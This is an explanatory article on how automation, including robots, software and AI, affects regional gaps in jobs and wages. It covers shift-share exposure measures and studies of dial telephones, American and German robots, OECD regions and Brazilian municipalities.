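# Automation and regional inequality in jobs and wages: cities and coasts, rural areas and frontiers

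## The regional gaps and the terms needed to explain them

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before. It includes industrial robots, farm machinery, office software and artificial intelligence (AI). Its effects on jobs and pay differ between regions of a country because regions make different things, have different workforces and trade on different terms with the rest of the world. Economists often describe large cities and well-connected coasts as doing better out of automation than rural areas, remote interiors and frontier regions. This pattern holds in some countries and for some technologies, but elsewhere it is weak or reversed. The comparison also depends heavily on which regions one chooses and what one counts as doing better.

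In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young women in the United States. Operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, the company that ran most of the network, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. It did this one city at a time, so cities lost operator jobs at different times. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to compare 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. Their census data, from 1910 to 1940, cover young white American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired nearly all its operators. After a city switched, the number of these women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women in work did not change on average. Those who came of age after the switch became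 typists, secretaries and waitresses instead.

Employment did not fall on average after the switch to dial, but in cities that depended mainly on manufacturing, the loss of switchboard jobs tended to outweigh gains in other work. Employment also fell in the cities hit hardest by the Great Depression. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that factory towns had less office work for young women who would once have become operators, because factories then hired mostly men. A town of shops and offices with the same population and dial equipment could hire these women. City size does not explain the difference, since their separate estimates for larger cities also show no average fall in employment.

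### Three different gaps

The gap between large, dense cities and sparsely populated rural areas is widening in Lithuania. Königs, Pinto and colleagues, in the second chapter of the *OECD Employment Outlook 2026*, found that the relative spread of median household incomes across Lithuanian regions nearly doubled from about 2010, as incomes grew fast in the capital, Vilnius, and slowly in many lagging regions. Capitals differ from other large cities, though. On average across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, high-value services such as finance, software and consulting supply 26.6% of jobs in capital-city regions, 17.8% in other metropolitan regions and 12.5% in non-metropolitan regions. Employment rates are only somewhat higher in capital-city regions than elsewhere, and are about the same in other metropolitan regions as in non-metropolitan ones. More than one metropolitan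 region in five lost population between 2001 and 2021.

The gap between coast and interior has to do with access, meaning how cheaply a region can reach buyers and suppliers elsewhere. In Türkiye, for example, high-unemployment regions cluster in the South-East, a landlocked area bordering Syria and Iraq, while the major ports lie far to the west. Königs and colleagues attribute the cluster to long-standing gaps in development, though distance from the sea can be only one part of those gaps.

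A frontier region is a thinly settled area where farming, mining or logging is expanding into new land, usually far from large markets. Western Australia's North Outback, an iron-ore region, and Division No. 16 in Alberta, home to Canada's oil sands, nearly fit this definition. Both are among the top-income regions of their countries, which Königs and colleagues attribute to natural resources. But these are mining districts in rich countries, and a farming frontier in a developing economy may be very different.

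The three gaps overlap often enough to cause confusion. Istanbul is a large city, a port and a long-settled place all at once, so a comparison between Istanbul and a remote inland district cannot show which of the three advantages mattered. The exceptions are more informative:

- Italy's Mezzogiorno, the south of the peninsula and the islands, has a long coastline and several big ports, and its employment rates still trail those of the industrial north.
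- Bavaria has no coast and some of the lowest unemployment in Germany. Paris and Vilnius are inland too, and each has the highest median income in its country.
- Low unemployment in the United States stretches across the farmland of the Great Plains, while Germany's densely urban Ruhr, once a centre of coal and steel, has high unemployment.
- Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of Chile, is a remote region on the sea, and resource wealth puts it at the top of the country's income table.

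### How large the gaps are

Regional gaps are usually measured by the employment rate, the share of working-age residents who have a job. In over half of OECD countries, this rate differs by more than 20 percentage points between the highest and the lowest small region, a unit about the size of a French *département*. Because that range depends on two extreme places, Königs and colleagues also compare the top fifth of regions in each country with the bottom fifth. Using figures for 2024 or the latest year available, they find an average difference of 11.4 points. Italy has the widest gap at 24.8 points, followed by Canada at 17.4 and Israel at 17.3, while the gap is only 3.2 points in Czechia and 5.6 in Sweden. The unemployment rate in the worst fifth of regions is on average more than twice the rate in the best fifth, and more than four times in Italy, Belgium, Canada and the Slovak Republic.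 Comparisons between countries need some care because countries draw their regions differently, and smaller regions tend to produce larger measured gaps.

Differences in residents' age, schooling, household type and similar traits account for between a third and a half of the regional employment gap in the countries with suitable data. The remainder suggests that the places themselves affect employment, although residents may also differ in ways that no register records.

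In 21 of 29 countries, regions with low employment have been catching up since the early 2010s and the overall spread in regional employment has narrowed, though only modestly in most of them. Königs and colleagues cite estimates that wage inequality between local labour markets has roughly doubled since the 1970s in Canada, Germany and the United States and more than tripled in the United Kingdom. Over the past decade, this wage divergence has stalled or reversed in the large European economies, but not in North America.

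Differences between regions typically make up only about 5% of the inequality in household incomes within a country, and the rest lies between households in the same region. Where people live still affects their prospects. The OECD (2026) reports that people in the poorest regions are nearly 40% more likely to remain in the lowest-income group over five years than people in the most affluent regions. None of these figures isolates the effect of automation, because closed mines, weak schools and German reunification have also contributed to the gaps.

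### Local labour markets, exposure and adoption

A local labour market is an area within which most people both live and work. American researchers call it a commuting zone and draw its borders from data on journeys to work. Many other countries have not mapped such zones, so researchers there use small administrative regions instead, and commuting can then distort the figures. Vienna, for example, has high output per worker but a fairly low employment rate, partly because many people who work there live outside the city and are counted as employed where they live.

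Exposure is how much of a region's work a technology could affect. Researchers infer it from the local mix of industries or occupations, commonly by weighting national changes in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. In the third chapter of the *Employment Outlook*, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues matched worldwide patent applications for digital technologies to industries, then looked at where those industries employed people. A region can score high on such a measure before any firm there has bought the technology.

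Adoption is the actual use of a technology by firms or people in a place. Any American city with a manual switchboard in 1920 was exposed to the dial telephone, but only 332 of the nearly 3,000 cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's full sample had adopted it by 1940. AT&T mechanised because its network was growing, and the cities it chose were gaining population faster than others. A simple comparison of cities might therefore attribute jobs to the dial telephone that growth would have brought anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross's results held when they allowed for each city's expected growth, given its industries. Studies that rely on exposure largely avoid this problem, but they don't show who used the technology.

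### How one machine removes and creates work

Much of the research on automation uses a framework that *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) set out for whole economies. The framework separates three effects on the demand for labour, all of which a supermarket installing self-checkout tills can illustrate.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks. In a supermarket with self-checkout, for example, one attendant watches six tills that used to need six cashiers. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when lower costs lead to more output or spending. If the supermarket cuts its prices, customers buy more and it needs more workers to fill the shelves, or they spend what they saved elsewhere, such as at a hairdresser. New tasks are work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines.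 The supermarket might move some of its former cashiers to packing online orders, a job that few supermarkets had thirty years ago.

These effects matter for regional inequality because they need not occur in the same place. The cashiers lose hours where the shop is. If the chain keeps the savings as profit, its owners may spend them in another city, and the programmers who maintain the tills probably work in a large city. A small town can bear the whole displacement effect and receive little of the other two, even when the effects balance out nationally.

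The balance also differs by technology. The dial telephone had hardly any productivity effect. AT&T typically raised its rates when a city switched to dial, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Young women still found other work. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this growth as new work, though they found no similar sign in waitressing.

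*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But new work may not appear fast enough to replace the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

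### What it means for a region to fare better

A region can do well on one measure and badly on another. The employment rate measures the share of residents who work, but not what they earn. Wage figures exclude people without jobs. Job quality includes security, hours and whether an employer pays more than others would for the same skills. Income after housing costs comes closest to showing what a household can live on, but it is the hardest of the four to find for small regions.

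A region can rank first on one of these measures and last on another. In Belgium, the Brussels region has the highest output per head and the lowest median disposable income, while the reverse is true of Arlon, a Walloon district on the border with Luxembourg. In Sweden, regional employment rates have converged since the early 2010s, but regional incomes have diverged, with Stockholm pulling ahead. The income figures from Königs and colleagues do not account for local living costs. Rents are generally higher in richer regions, so the figures usually overstate the gap in living standards. A worker who moves to the capital for an extra €300 a month but pays €400 more in rent has €100 less each month for everything else.

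The telephone cities had a mild version of the same divergence. Employment of young women held steady after the switch, but the typical pay of the occupations they worked in fell by about 1%. The drop was about 2% for those aged 16 to 20, who more often became waitresses than typists.

### Places and people

Employment in a place can recover even if the workers who lost their jobs there do not. The most detailed evidence comes from a trade shock, not automation. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed American workers from 2000 to 2019 in commuting zones whose factories faced a surge of imports from China. Barreto and colleagues restate its results for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, which is between the 80th and 90th percentile. By 2018, relative to the average zone, such a zone had lost about one in seven manufacturing jobs, but its total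 employment had risen by 1.4% of its original working-age population because services added more jobs than factories lost.

The exposed zone had more than recovered the jobs it lost, but its employment rate had fallen further than elsewhere. Both can be true if fewer people move away. For example, a town that goes from 700 jobs and 1,000 adults to 720 jobs and 1,060 adults has gained jobs, but its employment rate has dropped from 70% to 68%.

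Autor and colleagues found that many of the new jobs also went to young adults and immigrants in their first jobs, rather than to the former factory workers. These jobs were largely in restaurants, shops, schools and local medical services, where pay is low for a given level of skill. The former factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or take lower-paid work outside manufacturing, and less likely to take a job in another commuting zone.

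It would be a mistake to apply the numbers for imports to automation, but the separation between effects on places and effects on people does seem to apply. In regions exposed to digital technology between 2012 and 2017, Barreto and colleagues found that the decline in routine manual jobs, which involve physical tasks that follow set rules, came entirely from people moving out of employment, even as total employment in those regions rose. Feigenbaum and Gross found a similar pattern among telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s. They traced operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women and with operators in cities that kept their switchboards. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had switched to dial were less likely to be working, especially the older ones. Those still working were about ten percentage points more likely to have moved into a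 lower-paying tier of occupations. Yet the employment rate of the next generation of young women in the same cities had not changed.

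## How a region's industries and occupations set its exposure

Feigenbaum and Gross knew the date on which each American city switched to dial telephones, but economists rarely have such precise records for robots or software. They usually know how fast each industry is automating nationally and how many people work in it in each region. A shift-share measure combines these two facts to estimate each region's exposure.

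### The shift-share formula

To find the exposure of a region r, take each industry j, multiply its share of the region's jobs by the national change in automation in that industry, and add up the results:

Exposure of r = Σ over all j of (share of r's jobs in j) × (national change in automation in j)

The national change is the "shift", and the local job share is the "share". The table below applies the formula to an invented town and city in a country with three industries.

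| Industry | National rise in robots per 1,000 workers | Town: share of jobs | Town: share × rise | City: share of jobs | City: share × rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car making | 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Food processing | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Services | 0 | 70% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Exposure | | | 1.10 | | 0.23 |

The town's exposure is nearly five times the city's, but the town may still get fewer robots, because exposure measures the change relative to the size of the local workforce. If the town has 10,000 workers and the city has a million, the town would get 11 new robots and the city 230.

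The formula assumes that car makers everywhere add robots at the national rate, which is never quite true. Economists accept this error because firms may automate where business is already growing, as AT&T did with the dial telephone, and conditions in one town have little influence on the national rate unless most of the industry is there. They also use job shares from before the change, since later shares would already reflect any jobs that machines had removed. Barreto and colleagues, for example, combine job shares from 2010 with patents from 2012 to 2021.

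### Specialised regions

The more a region depends on a few industries, the more its exposure to automation can differ from the national average. Economists often measure this dependence with the Krugman index, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each industry's share of jobs in the region and its share in the rest of the country.

Barreto and colleagues give the example of a region where certain industries provide 40% of jobs, against 20% in the rest of the country. For the region to match the rest of the country, 20% of its workers would have to change industry. The average across regions in the 14 OECD countries they studied is also about 20%. Some regions have almost the same mix as their country, while in the most specialised ones at least 50% of workers would have to change industry.

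The index limits how far a region's exposure can differ from that of the rest of the country. In the invented example, the rise in robots per thousand workers runs from 0 in services to 5 in car making. For a region with an index of 0.2, the largest possible gap arises when 20% of its workers make cars while their counterparts elsewhere work in services. Its exposure is then higher than the rest of the country's by 0.2 × 5, or 1 robot per thousand workers. With an index of 0.5, the gap can reach 2.5. A highly specialised region can also be less exposed than the rest of the country. One full of universities, hospitals or government offices may have almost no exposure to robots.

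There is also reason to expect the same exposure to do more harm in a specialised region, though the evidence for this is weak, at least for manufacturing. Workers who lose their jobs in such a region have similar skills, look for work at the same time and find few other industries nearby, and local shops lose their custom. Riccio, Staccioli and Virgillito (2025), in *European regional employment and exposure to labour-saving technical change*, used data for 2011 to 2023 to compare regions with above-average and below-average shares of factory jobs. The link between exposure and slower employment growth was only slightly stronger in the more industrial regions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

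### From tasks to regional scores

Industry data do not show what individual workers do. An accountant at a car company's head office and a welder in its factory both count as workers in car making, though a welding robot can replace only the welder. Many researchers therefore start from occupations.

Researchers first break each occupation into tasks, usually with O*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. They then score how well a technology can do each task, average the scores for each occupation, and weight those averages by each occupation's share of local jobs. The weighting is the same as in the shift-share formula, with occupations in place of industries and technology scores in place of national changes.

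Much of the disagreement between indices comes from how they score exposure. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose estimates dominated the debate in the 2010s, relied on experts' judgements of what computers would be able to do. In 2019 the economist Michael Webb gave an occupation a high score if pairs of words from its task descriptions, such as "inspect" and "weld", were also common in the titles of patents for a given technology. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, would let a person finish it in half the time with no loss of quality.

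### Small cities in the United States

In an early study of cities, *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (2018), Frank, Sun and colleagues applied Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to 2014 data on some 700 occupations in 380 American urban areas. They estimated that computers could take over or change 65% of jobs in the 50 smallest cities and 60% in the 50 largest.

Estimates of the share of jobs at risk vary too widely to be very reliable. Frey and Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk, while a more cautious study for the OECD put the figure at 9%. Frank and colleagues argued that the ranking of cities could be right even if the levels were wrong, and small cities also ranked as more exposed on the more cautious estimates. But on those estimates the correlation between city size and expected impact weakened from −0.53 to −0.26. Frank and colleagues also left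 out rural areas.

Cashiers contributed more to the gap than any other occupation, because small cities have proportionally more of them and Frey and Osborne rated the job as easy to automate. Yet cashiers score only 0.07 on Riccio and colleagues' index, which runs from 0 for legal professionals to 1 for manufacturing labourers. That index is based on patents for labour-saving robots, so it leaves out self-checkout tills. A town with many supermarkets can therefore look highly exposed on Frey and Osborne's ratings but safe on the robot index.

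Software developers also widened the gap, because large cities have more of them and Frey and Osborne considered their work hard to automate. The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024), which applies Eloundou and colleagues' scores to regions, listed programmers among the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Having more programmers therefore raises a city's exposure on these newer scores, though it lowers it on Frey and Osborne's.

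Frank and colleagues also described large cities as more specialised than small ones. They measured how evenly a city's workers are spread across occupations, and found a heavy concentration of managers and technical professionals in large cities. The Krugman index instead compares a region's industries with those of the rest of the country. A large city can have an uneven mix of occupations while its mix of industries stays close to the national one, so this finding is consistent with small places depending on a few industries.

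### Robots, software and AI in European regions

Cnossen and Koster (2024), in *The Geography of New Technology*, mapped exposure to robots, software and AI across 227 European regions by combining Webb's patent scores with the occupations of workers in each region in 2016. "Robots" means industrial robots, and "software" means programs that follow rules a person has written in advance. "AI" means machine learning, in which a system learns from examples or by trial and error. Its uses include predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan and operating factory machinery, so the category is older and much broader than generative AI.

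Capital regions such as Paris, Warsaw, Berlin and Bucharest had lower exposure to robots and software than other regions of their countries. Exposure to AI followed education more closely. With other regional traits held equal, each extra percentage point in the share of residents with a degree was associated with an AI score about half a point higher and a robot score a quarter of a point lower, on a 100-point scale. These links are not very secure, because when Cnossen and Koster divided manufacturing by its level of technology, the link with AI shrank by more than two-thirds and the link with robots disappeared.

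Denser regions were also slightly more exposed to AI. Regions with twice the population density tended to score only about one point higher on AI exposure, while scores ranged from 28 in the least exposed region to 95 in the most exposed. The link between density and exposure was clear only in Eastern and Southern Europe.

In Western Europe, regions with high exposure to robots tended to have low exposure to AI (a correlation of −0.53), and the same was true in the Nordic countries (−0.64). In Eastern and Southern Europe, regions with high exposure to one tended to have high exposure to the other (0.77 and 0.82). Regions in Romania, Poland and Greece had high average scores on all three technologies. This is partly because regions with more factory jobs score higher on all three, including AI, since the machine-learning patents in Webb's measure match factory tasks as well as office ones.

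Exposure to digital technology as a whole is more urban. Barreto and colleagues used patents to measure exposure to 40 digital technologies. They found that university-educated workers in Europe and Canada tend to live in the more exposed regions, partly because many of them move to cities. The average factory worker in 2011 lived in a region with slightly below-average exposure.

### Why Brazil's map differs from the OECD's

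The OECD has published two regional indices that give opposite results. For the older one, experts rated which skills machines could replace with the technology available at the end of 2021. An occupation counts as high-risk if machines could replace more than a quarter of its skills. According to the OECD's *AI and automation are shifting skills and deepening regional labour shortages*, 7% of workers in capital regions held high-risk jobs in 2022, compared with 13% in other regions. In Europe, the share was about 4% in cities and 9% in rural areas.

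The newer index covers generative AI and counts workers as exposed if a language model could halve the time needed for at least 20% of their tasks. By this standard, the OECD finds that 32% of urban workers and 21% of other workers are exposed. Greater London has the smallest share of high-risk jobs of any OECD region on the older index but the highest exposure to generative AI. La Guajira, in northern Colombia, has the largest share of high-risk jobs in the OECD, at almost 29%, but the lowest exposure to generative AI in its country.

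Lopes and Souza's study of Brazil, *Efeitos da inteligência artificial sobre o emprego e renda*, seems to contradict the urban pattern for AI. They adapted Webb's method, scoring occupations by matching the titles of AI patents registered in Brazil with official descriptions of Brazilian occupations. They then weighted the scores by the formal jobs in each municipality in 2024. Lopes (2026), in *Efeitos da inteligência artificial sobre a renda e o emprego no Brasil*, describes the underlying occupation index as the first for the country.

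The most exposed municipality is Comendador Gomes, a farming district in the state of Minas Gerais with 2,773 residents. Its score is 0.62, compared with 0.08 for the median municipality and 0.05 for São Paulo. All 27 capitals, counting Brasília, fall below the median, and 24 of them are in the lowest quarter. Lopes and Souza put all the capitals in the lowest quarter, but in their data Manaus, João Pessoa and Natal are above the cut-off. In most of the country, municipalities with high exposure tend to have smaller economies.

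The two sets of results differ mainly because the indices cover different technologies. The Brazilian patent search included terms such as "computer vision", "intelligent robotics" and "data mining" alongside language processing. The highest-scoring occupations were production supervisors and clerks who check and record goods, both common in places that process and ship farm products. The OECD's generative AI index gives higher scores to work with text, data and code. It classes 5% of agricultural workers in the European Union as exposed, compared with 71% of those in information and communications.

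The results also differ because the studies weight places differently. A ranking of municipalities counts each one equally, whatever its size. João Costa, in the north-eastern state of Piauí, ranks second in Brazil with only 36 formal jobs, so a single employer could put it near the top or the bottom. The OECD's urban and rural figures are shares of workers, so a place with 36 jobs barely affects them.

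The capitals more likely score low because they have more of the jobs that score low on this index than because of their wide range of occupations, as Lopes and Souza argue. A broad mix of jobs can explain why no capital has an extreme score, but it should put a city near the average, not consistently below it. Comendador Gomes fits their argument better, as its jobs fall into just 71 groups of occupations.

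The index also leaves out informal work, meaning paid work outside labour law, tax records and social insurance. It does not count smallholders or street traders, so a few large employers can determine a poor municipality's score. Comendador Gomes has 2,427 formal jobs, almost one for every resident, including children, which suggests that many of its workers live elsewhere. If machines replaced its workers, most of the harm might fall on neighbouring towns.

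The Brazilian results are therefore poor evidence that generative AI affects small towns more than large cities. They are better evidence that other kinds of AI, such as cameras that sort fruit or software that records deliveries, could affect towns that depend on routine production.

### Where exposure scores mislead

Researchers score a technology as it stands at one date, so their scores can become outdated. The OECD based its generative AI scores on ChatGPT 3.5, which newer systems have long since surpassed, and on software that developers might soon build around such a model. It assumed no major advance in the models themselves, so tasks that looked safe then may not be safe now.

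Exposure scores describe only the jobs that remain. Southern Italy is among the least exposed parts of Europe on the robot index, which Riccio and colleagues attribute to the factories it has already lost. A low score can therefore mean either that a region's work is hard to automate or that the region has little left to automate. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing the region's history.

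The indices also don't account for regional differences in what people with the same job title do. A farm worker may drive a satellite-guided harvester in one region and cut cane by hand in another. Riccio and colleagues assume that Europeans do the same tasks as Americans with the same job title. Lopes and Souza avoid part of this problem by using Brazilian job descriptions, but each description still applies to the whole of Brazil. Those descriptions also lack the American data on how often workers do each task and how much it matters. Lopes and Souza therefore give every task equal weight, even if workers do one once a month and another for most of the day.

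Even an accurate exposure score would not show whether a technology replaces workers or helps them. Cnossen and Koster give the example of writing, which is part of many jobs. AI could take over some of the writing or help the worker write better, and the job's score would be the same either way.

For developing economies, the most serious omission is probably the cost of labour. Suppose a packing machine costs $20,000 a year and does the work of two people. Where each of them earns $15,000, the firm saves $10,000 a year by using the machine. Where each earns $6,000, it would lose $8,000. Both places have the same exposure, but the firm has a reason to buy the machine only in the first. In remote regions, unreliable electricity or long waits for spare parts often add to the cost of using machines. Lopes and Souza recognise in their theory that firms replace workers only when machines are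 cheaper. One version of their index weights each occupation by its total wages instead of its number of workers, but neither version compares the cost of labour with the cost of a machine.

Low wages may help explain why some poorer regions look so exposed. Cnossen and Koster suggest that Eastern Europe is at an earlier stage of adjustment to software than Western Europe, and note that low wages and strong job protection can slow adoption. Firms in Romania or Poland may have kept people in jobs that firms in richer countries automated years ago. If so, the high scores there partly reflect cheap labour, and firms could automate those jobs as wages rise or machines become cheaper.

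## What robots and digital technology did to local employment in rich countries

Exposure measures what machines could do in a region. To find out how they affected jobs, economists compare how employment changed in more and less exposed regions as the machines spread. The best-known study of this kind, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), covers industrial robots in the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States from 1990 to 2007. The study period ends in 2007 so that the job losses of the Great Recession would not distort the results.

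A machine counts here as an industrial robot only if it works without an operator and a firm can reprogram it for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, which excludes looms and cranes. Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. Car makers use 38% of industrial robots and electronics firms another 15%, so the increase was very uneven across industries, and therefore across places.

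### Why the study uses European robots

American firms sometimes buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly. This can distort the simplest test, which is to calculate each zone's exposure from the rise in robots in each American industry and see whether the more exposed zones lost jobs. If a union wins higher wages in the car industry, for example, car makers may buy more robots and also hire fewer people. The test would then count job losses caused by the higher wages as an effect of robots. A recession in Detroit could also distort the result, because so much of the car industry is there that a local slump can change how many robots the whole industry buys.

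Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts robot use in American regions but should have no other connection with jobs there. They chose the spread of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, where firms were ahead of American firms in adopting them. A recession in Detroit does not lead Danish factories to buy robots. If the same industries adopt robots in both Europe and America, the most likely reason is that robots have become better at the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo left Germany out of the main measure because it was so far ahead of the other countries.

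The method has four steps:

1. For each of 19 industries, they calculated the average rise in robots per thousand workers in the five European countries, minus the rise that growth in output would have brought anyway. Suppose an industry starts with 2 robots per thousand workers, ends with 6, and increases its output by 50%. Output growth accounts for 1 of the 4 extra robots, so the adjusted rise is 3.
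2. They weighted these adjusted rises by each industry's share of a zone's jobs in 1970.
3. They used the resulting European exposure to predict each zone's exposure to American robots.
4. They compared the predicted exposure with changes in employment and wages. In doing so they allowed for differences between zones in population, age, education, ethnicity, manufacturing, routine work and competition from Chinese imports.

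### Jobs and wages in exposed American zones

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population working as private-sector employees by 0.39 percentage points and lowered hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that each robot reduced employment in the affected zone by about six jobs relative to others. They estimate that competition from Chinese imports lowered employment about two and a half times as much over the same period.

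The invented town and city described earlier had exposures of 1.10 and 0.23, a difference of 0.87. At the American rates, the town's employment rate would fall by 0.34 percentage points relative to the city's (0.87 × 0.39), and its wages by 0.67% (0.87 × 0.77). If the town has 16,000 residents, the employment gap is about 54 jobs.

Local areas lost six jobs per robot, more than one machine could plausibly replace by itself, and the rest of the loss came from lower local spending. Most of the jobs lost were in manufacturing, among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials, but employment also fell in shops, construction and personal services. Men lost more than women. No educational group gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it.

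Wage income fell sharply in the exposed zones, but income from other sources, such as profits, showed no clear change. Acemoglu and Restrepo see this as a sign that the owners of firms that install or use robots often live elsewhere. The savings can go to people outside the town that loses the jobs, as with the supermarket chain described earlier.

Robots widened the gap between places that made cars and places that did not. Both groups included large cities and small towns, and the places that lost most were not especially rural. Detroit had the highest exposure to robots, about nine robots per thousand workers higher than in West Palm Beach, on the Florida coast. The ten most exposed zones also included Wilmington, Delaware, and much smaller places such as Alpena, Michigan, and Defiance, Ohio.

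When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment loss per robot was about 40% smaller and the wage loss about 40% larger. They suggest that wages in the affected zones kept falling and that this brought back some of the jobs. Judged only by its employment rate, such a zone would seem to be recovering even as its workers' pay fell further behind.

### Why regional comparisons cannot give national totals

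All of these estimates are relative effects, meaning differences between more and less exposed regions, so they leave out anything that changes employment everywhere by the same amount. If robots make cars cheaper, for example, households across the country have more to spend on other things, even in regions without robots.

The table applies three possible nationwide effects to the invented town and city. In each case, local employment falls by 0.39 points per unit of exposure.

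| Effect shared by both places | Town: change in employment rate | City: change in employment rate | Town minus city |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.60 points | +0.17 | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| None | −0.43 | −0.09 | −0.34 |
| −0.60 points | −1.03 | −0.69 | −0.34 |

In the top row, robots raise employment in both places, but the comparison shows a loss of 0.34 points for the town. An economist who sees only the last column cannot tell the three cases apart. Adding up every region's relative losses would produce a national job loss even if employment had risen in every region.

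Economists need a model of how regions affect one another to turn the local estimates into a national figure. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, regions trade goods, so a robot in one region lowers prices in all of them, and households across the country share the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that robots cut costs by about 30% and that each robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. They choose the remaining values, such as how readily people stop working when pay falls, so that the model reproduces the local estimates.

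In the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. The local effects are almost twice as large as these national figures, which appear in the paper's summary and are easy to mistake for local ones. The 2020 estimates replaced a working-paper version's ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

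The difference between 0.39 and 0.2 suggests that benefits shared across the country made up for roughly half of the average local loss. If the invented country had the same shared gain of about 0.19 points, employment would fall by 0.24 points in the town and rise by 0.10 points in the city, so places with few robots can gain jobs even when national employment falls modestly. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures, which depend on further assumptions about how regions interact, than about the local ones.

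### Disputes over shift-share estimates

Even the local estimates depend on the unprovable assumption that, without robots, employment in the more exposed zones would have changed in the same way as in similar but less exposed zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no sign that the exposed zones were already falling behind between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived. This makes a long-running decline an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a different shock that began in the 1990s.

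The car industry's share of local jobs alone accounts for 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between zones. The economists Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift devised a measure of how much each industry contributes to a shift-share estimate. By that measure, cars have a weight of between 50% and 90% in the main results. If another shock hit American car towns in those years, the estimated effect of robots could include the damage it caused.

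Acemoglu and Restrepo separated robots in car making from robots in all other industries. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall in the employment rate of 0.46 percentage points if the robot was in car making and 0.37 points if it was in another industry. The difference is not statistically significant. This is probably their best evidence that the results reflect robots and not just Detroit's troubles.

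The European instrument would also fail if the same shock hurt an industry on both continents. For instance, competition from South Korean car makers might push both French and American firms to buy robots and cut jobs. But the estimates barely changed when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. Output also grew in the industries that adopted the most robots, which makes it unlikely that they bought robots because they were failing.

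Researchers also dispute how precise such estimates are. Two car-making zones a thousand miles apart share the car industry's ups and downs, so they are not independent evidence. A study can cover 722 zones and still draw its evidence from only 19 industries. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel developed margins of error that account for this. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their results this way and found no systematic difference.

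It is more certain that robots reduced employment than by how much. The estimated effect is about 30% smaller without a separate control for textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots but lost many jobs to imports and digital media. There is also no count of robots by commuting zone for this period. The nearest substitute is a list of firms that install and program robots, and these firms tend to be more numerous in the exposed zones.

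### Why Germany had a different result

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, yet its regions more exposed to robots did not lose jobs overall. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied German regions between 1994 and 2014. According to Barreto and colleagues' summary of the results, factory employment fell in the more exposed regions, but growth in service jobs made up for the loss. Many existing factory workers stayed with their employer and moved to different tasks. Those who lost out were mainly people entering the labour market, because factories had fewer openings for them.

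The opposite happened in American telephone exchanges, where the operators who already had jobs suffered most, while the next generation of young women found other work. As both cases show, total employment can stay steady while one generation loses out. Which generation that is seems to depend on whether employers keep and retrain their staff.

German employers may find it easier than American ones to move workers into new tasks when robots take over their old ones. Barreto and colleagues, discussing their results for Germany, point to vocational training, promotion within firms and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives. A welder with a broad technical qualification can more easily learn to maintain the robot that takes over the welding, and a firm that has agreed to avoid dismissals has a reason to provide the training.

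Germany's older workforce could be another reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of Europe's lead in robotics to a shortage of middle-aged production workers. A robot displaces nobody if it fills a post that the firm would have struggled to fill. Germany also exports robots, and its robot-related exports per worker are more than six times those of the United States. Some German regions therefore gain jobs in making robots as well as losing jobs to them.

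Local spending may explain the difference in services between the United States and Germany. In the United States, shops and builders in exposed zones lost business as factory workers lost income. If German factory workers mostly kept their jobs and pay, they would have kept spending. These explanations are all plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot show how much each one matters. The German result shows that an exposed region can lose factory jobs without losing employment overall.

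### Digital technology as a whole

Robots are only one form of automation, and an unusually good substitute for manual labour. Barreto and colleagues estimated the effects of a much broader group of 40 digital technologies, using the technologies' patents to measure exposure.

The TechXposure database scores how similar in meaning a patent application is to the official description of each industry. A patent for a system that guides vehicles between storage shelves, for example, would score high for warehousing and low for hairdressing. Barreto and colleagues then weighted each industry's score by its share of local jobs.

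The database also matches technologies with occupations, so the researchers could separate routine manual work from other work. For each group of occupations, they kept the quarter of technologies that matched it most closely and calculated a separate exposure score from those. A region can therefore score high for technologies relevant to assembly workers and low for those relevant to accountants, or the reverse.

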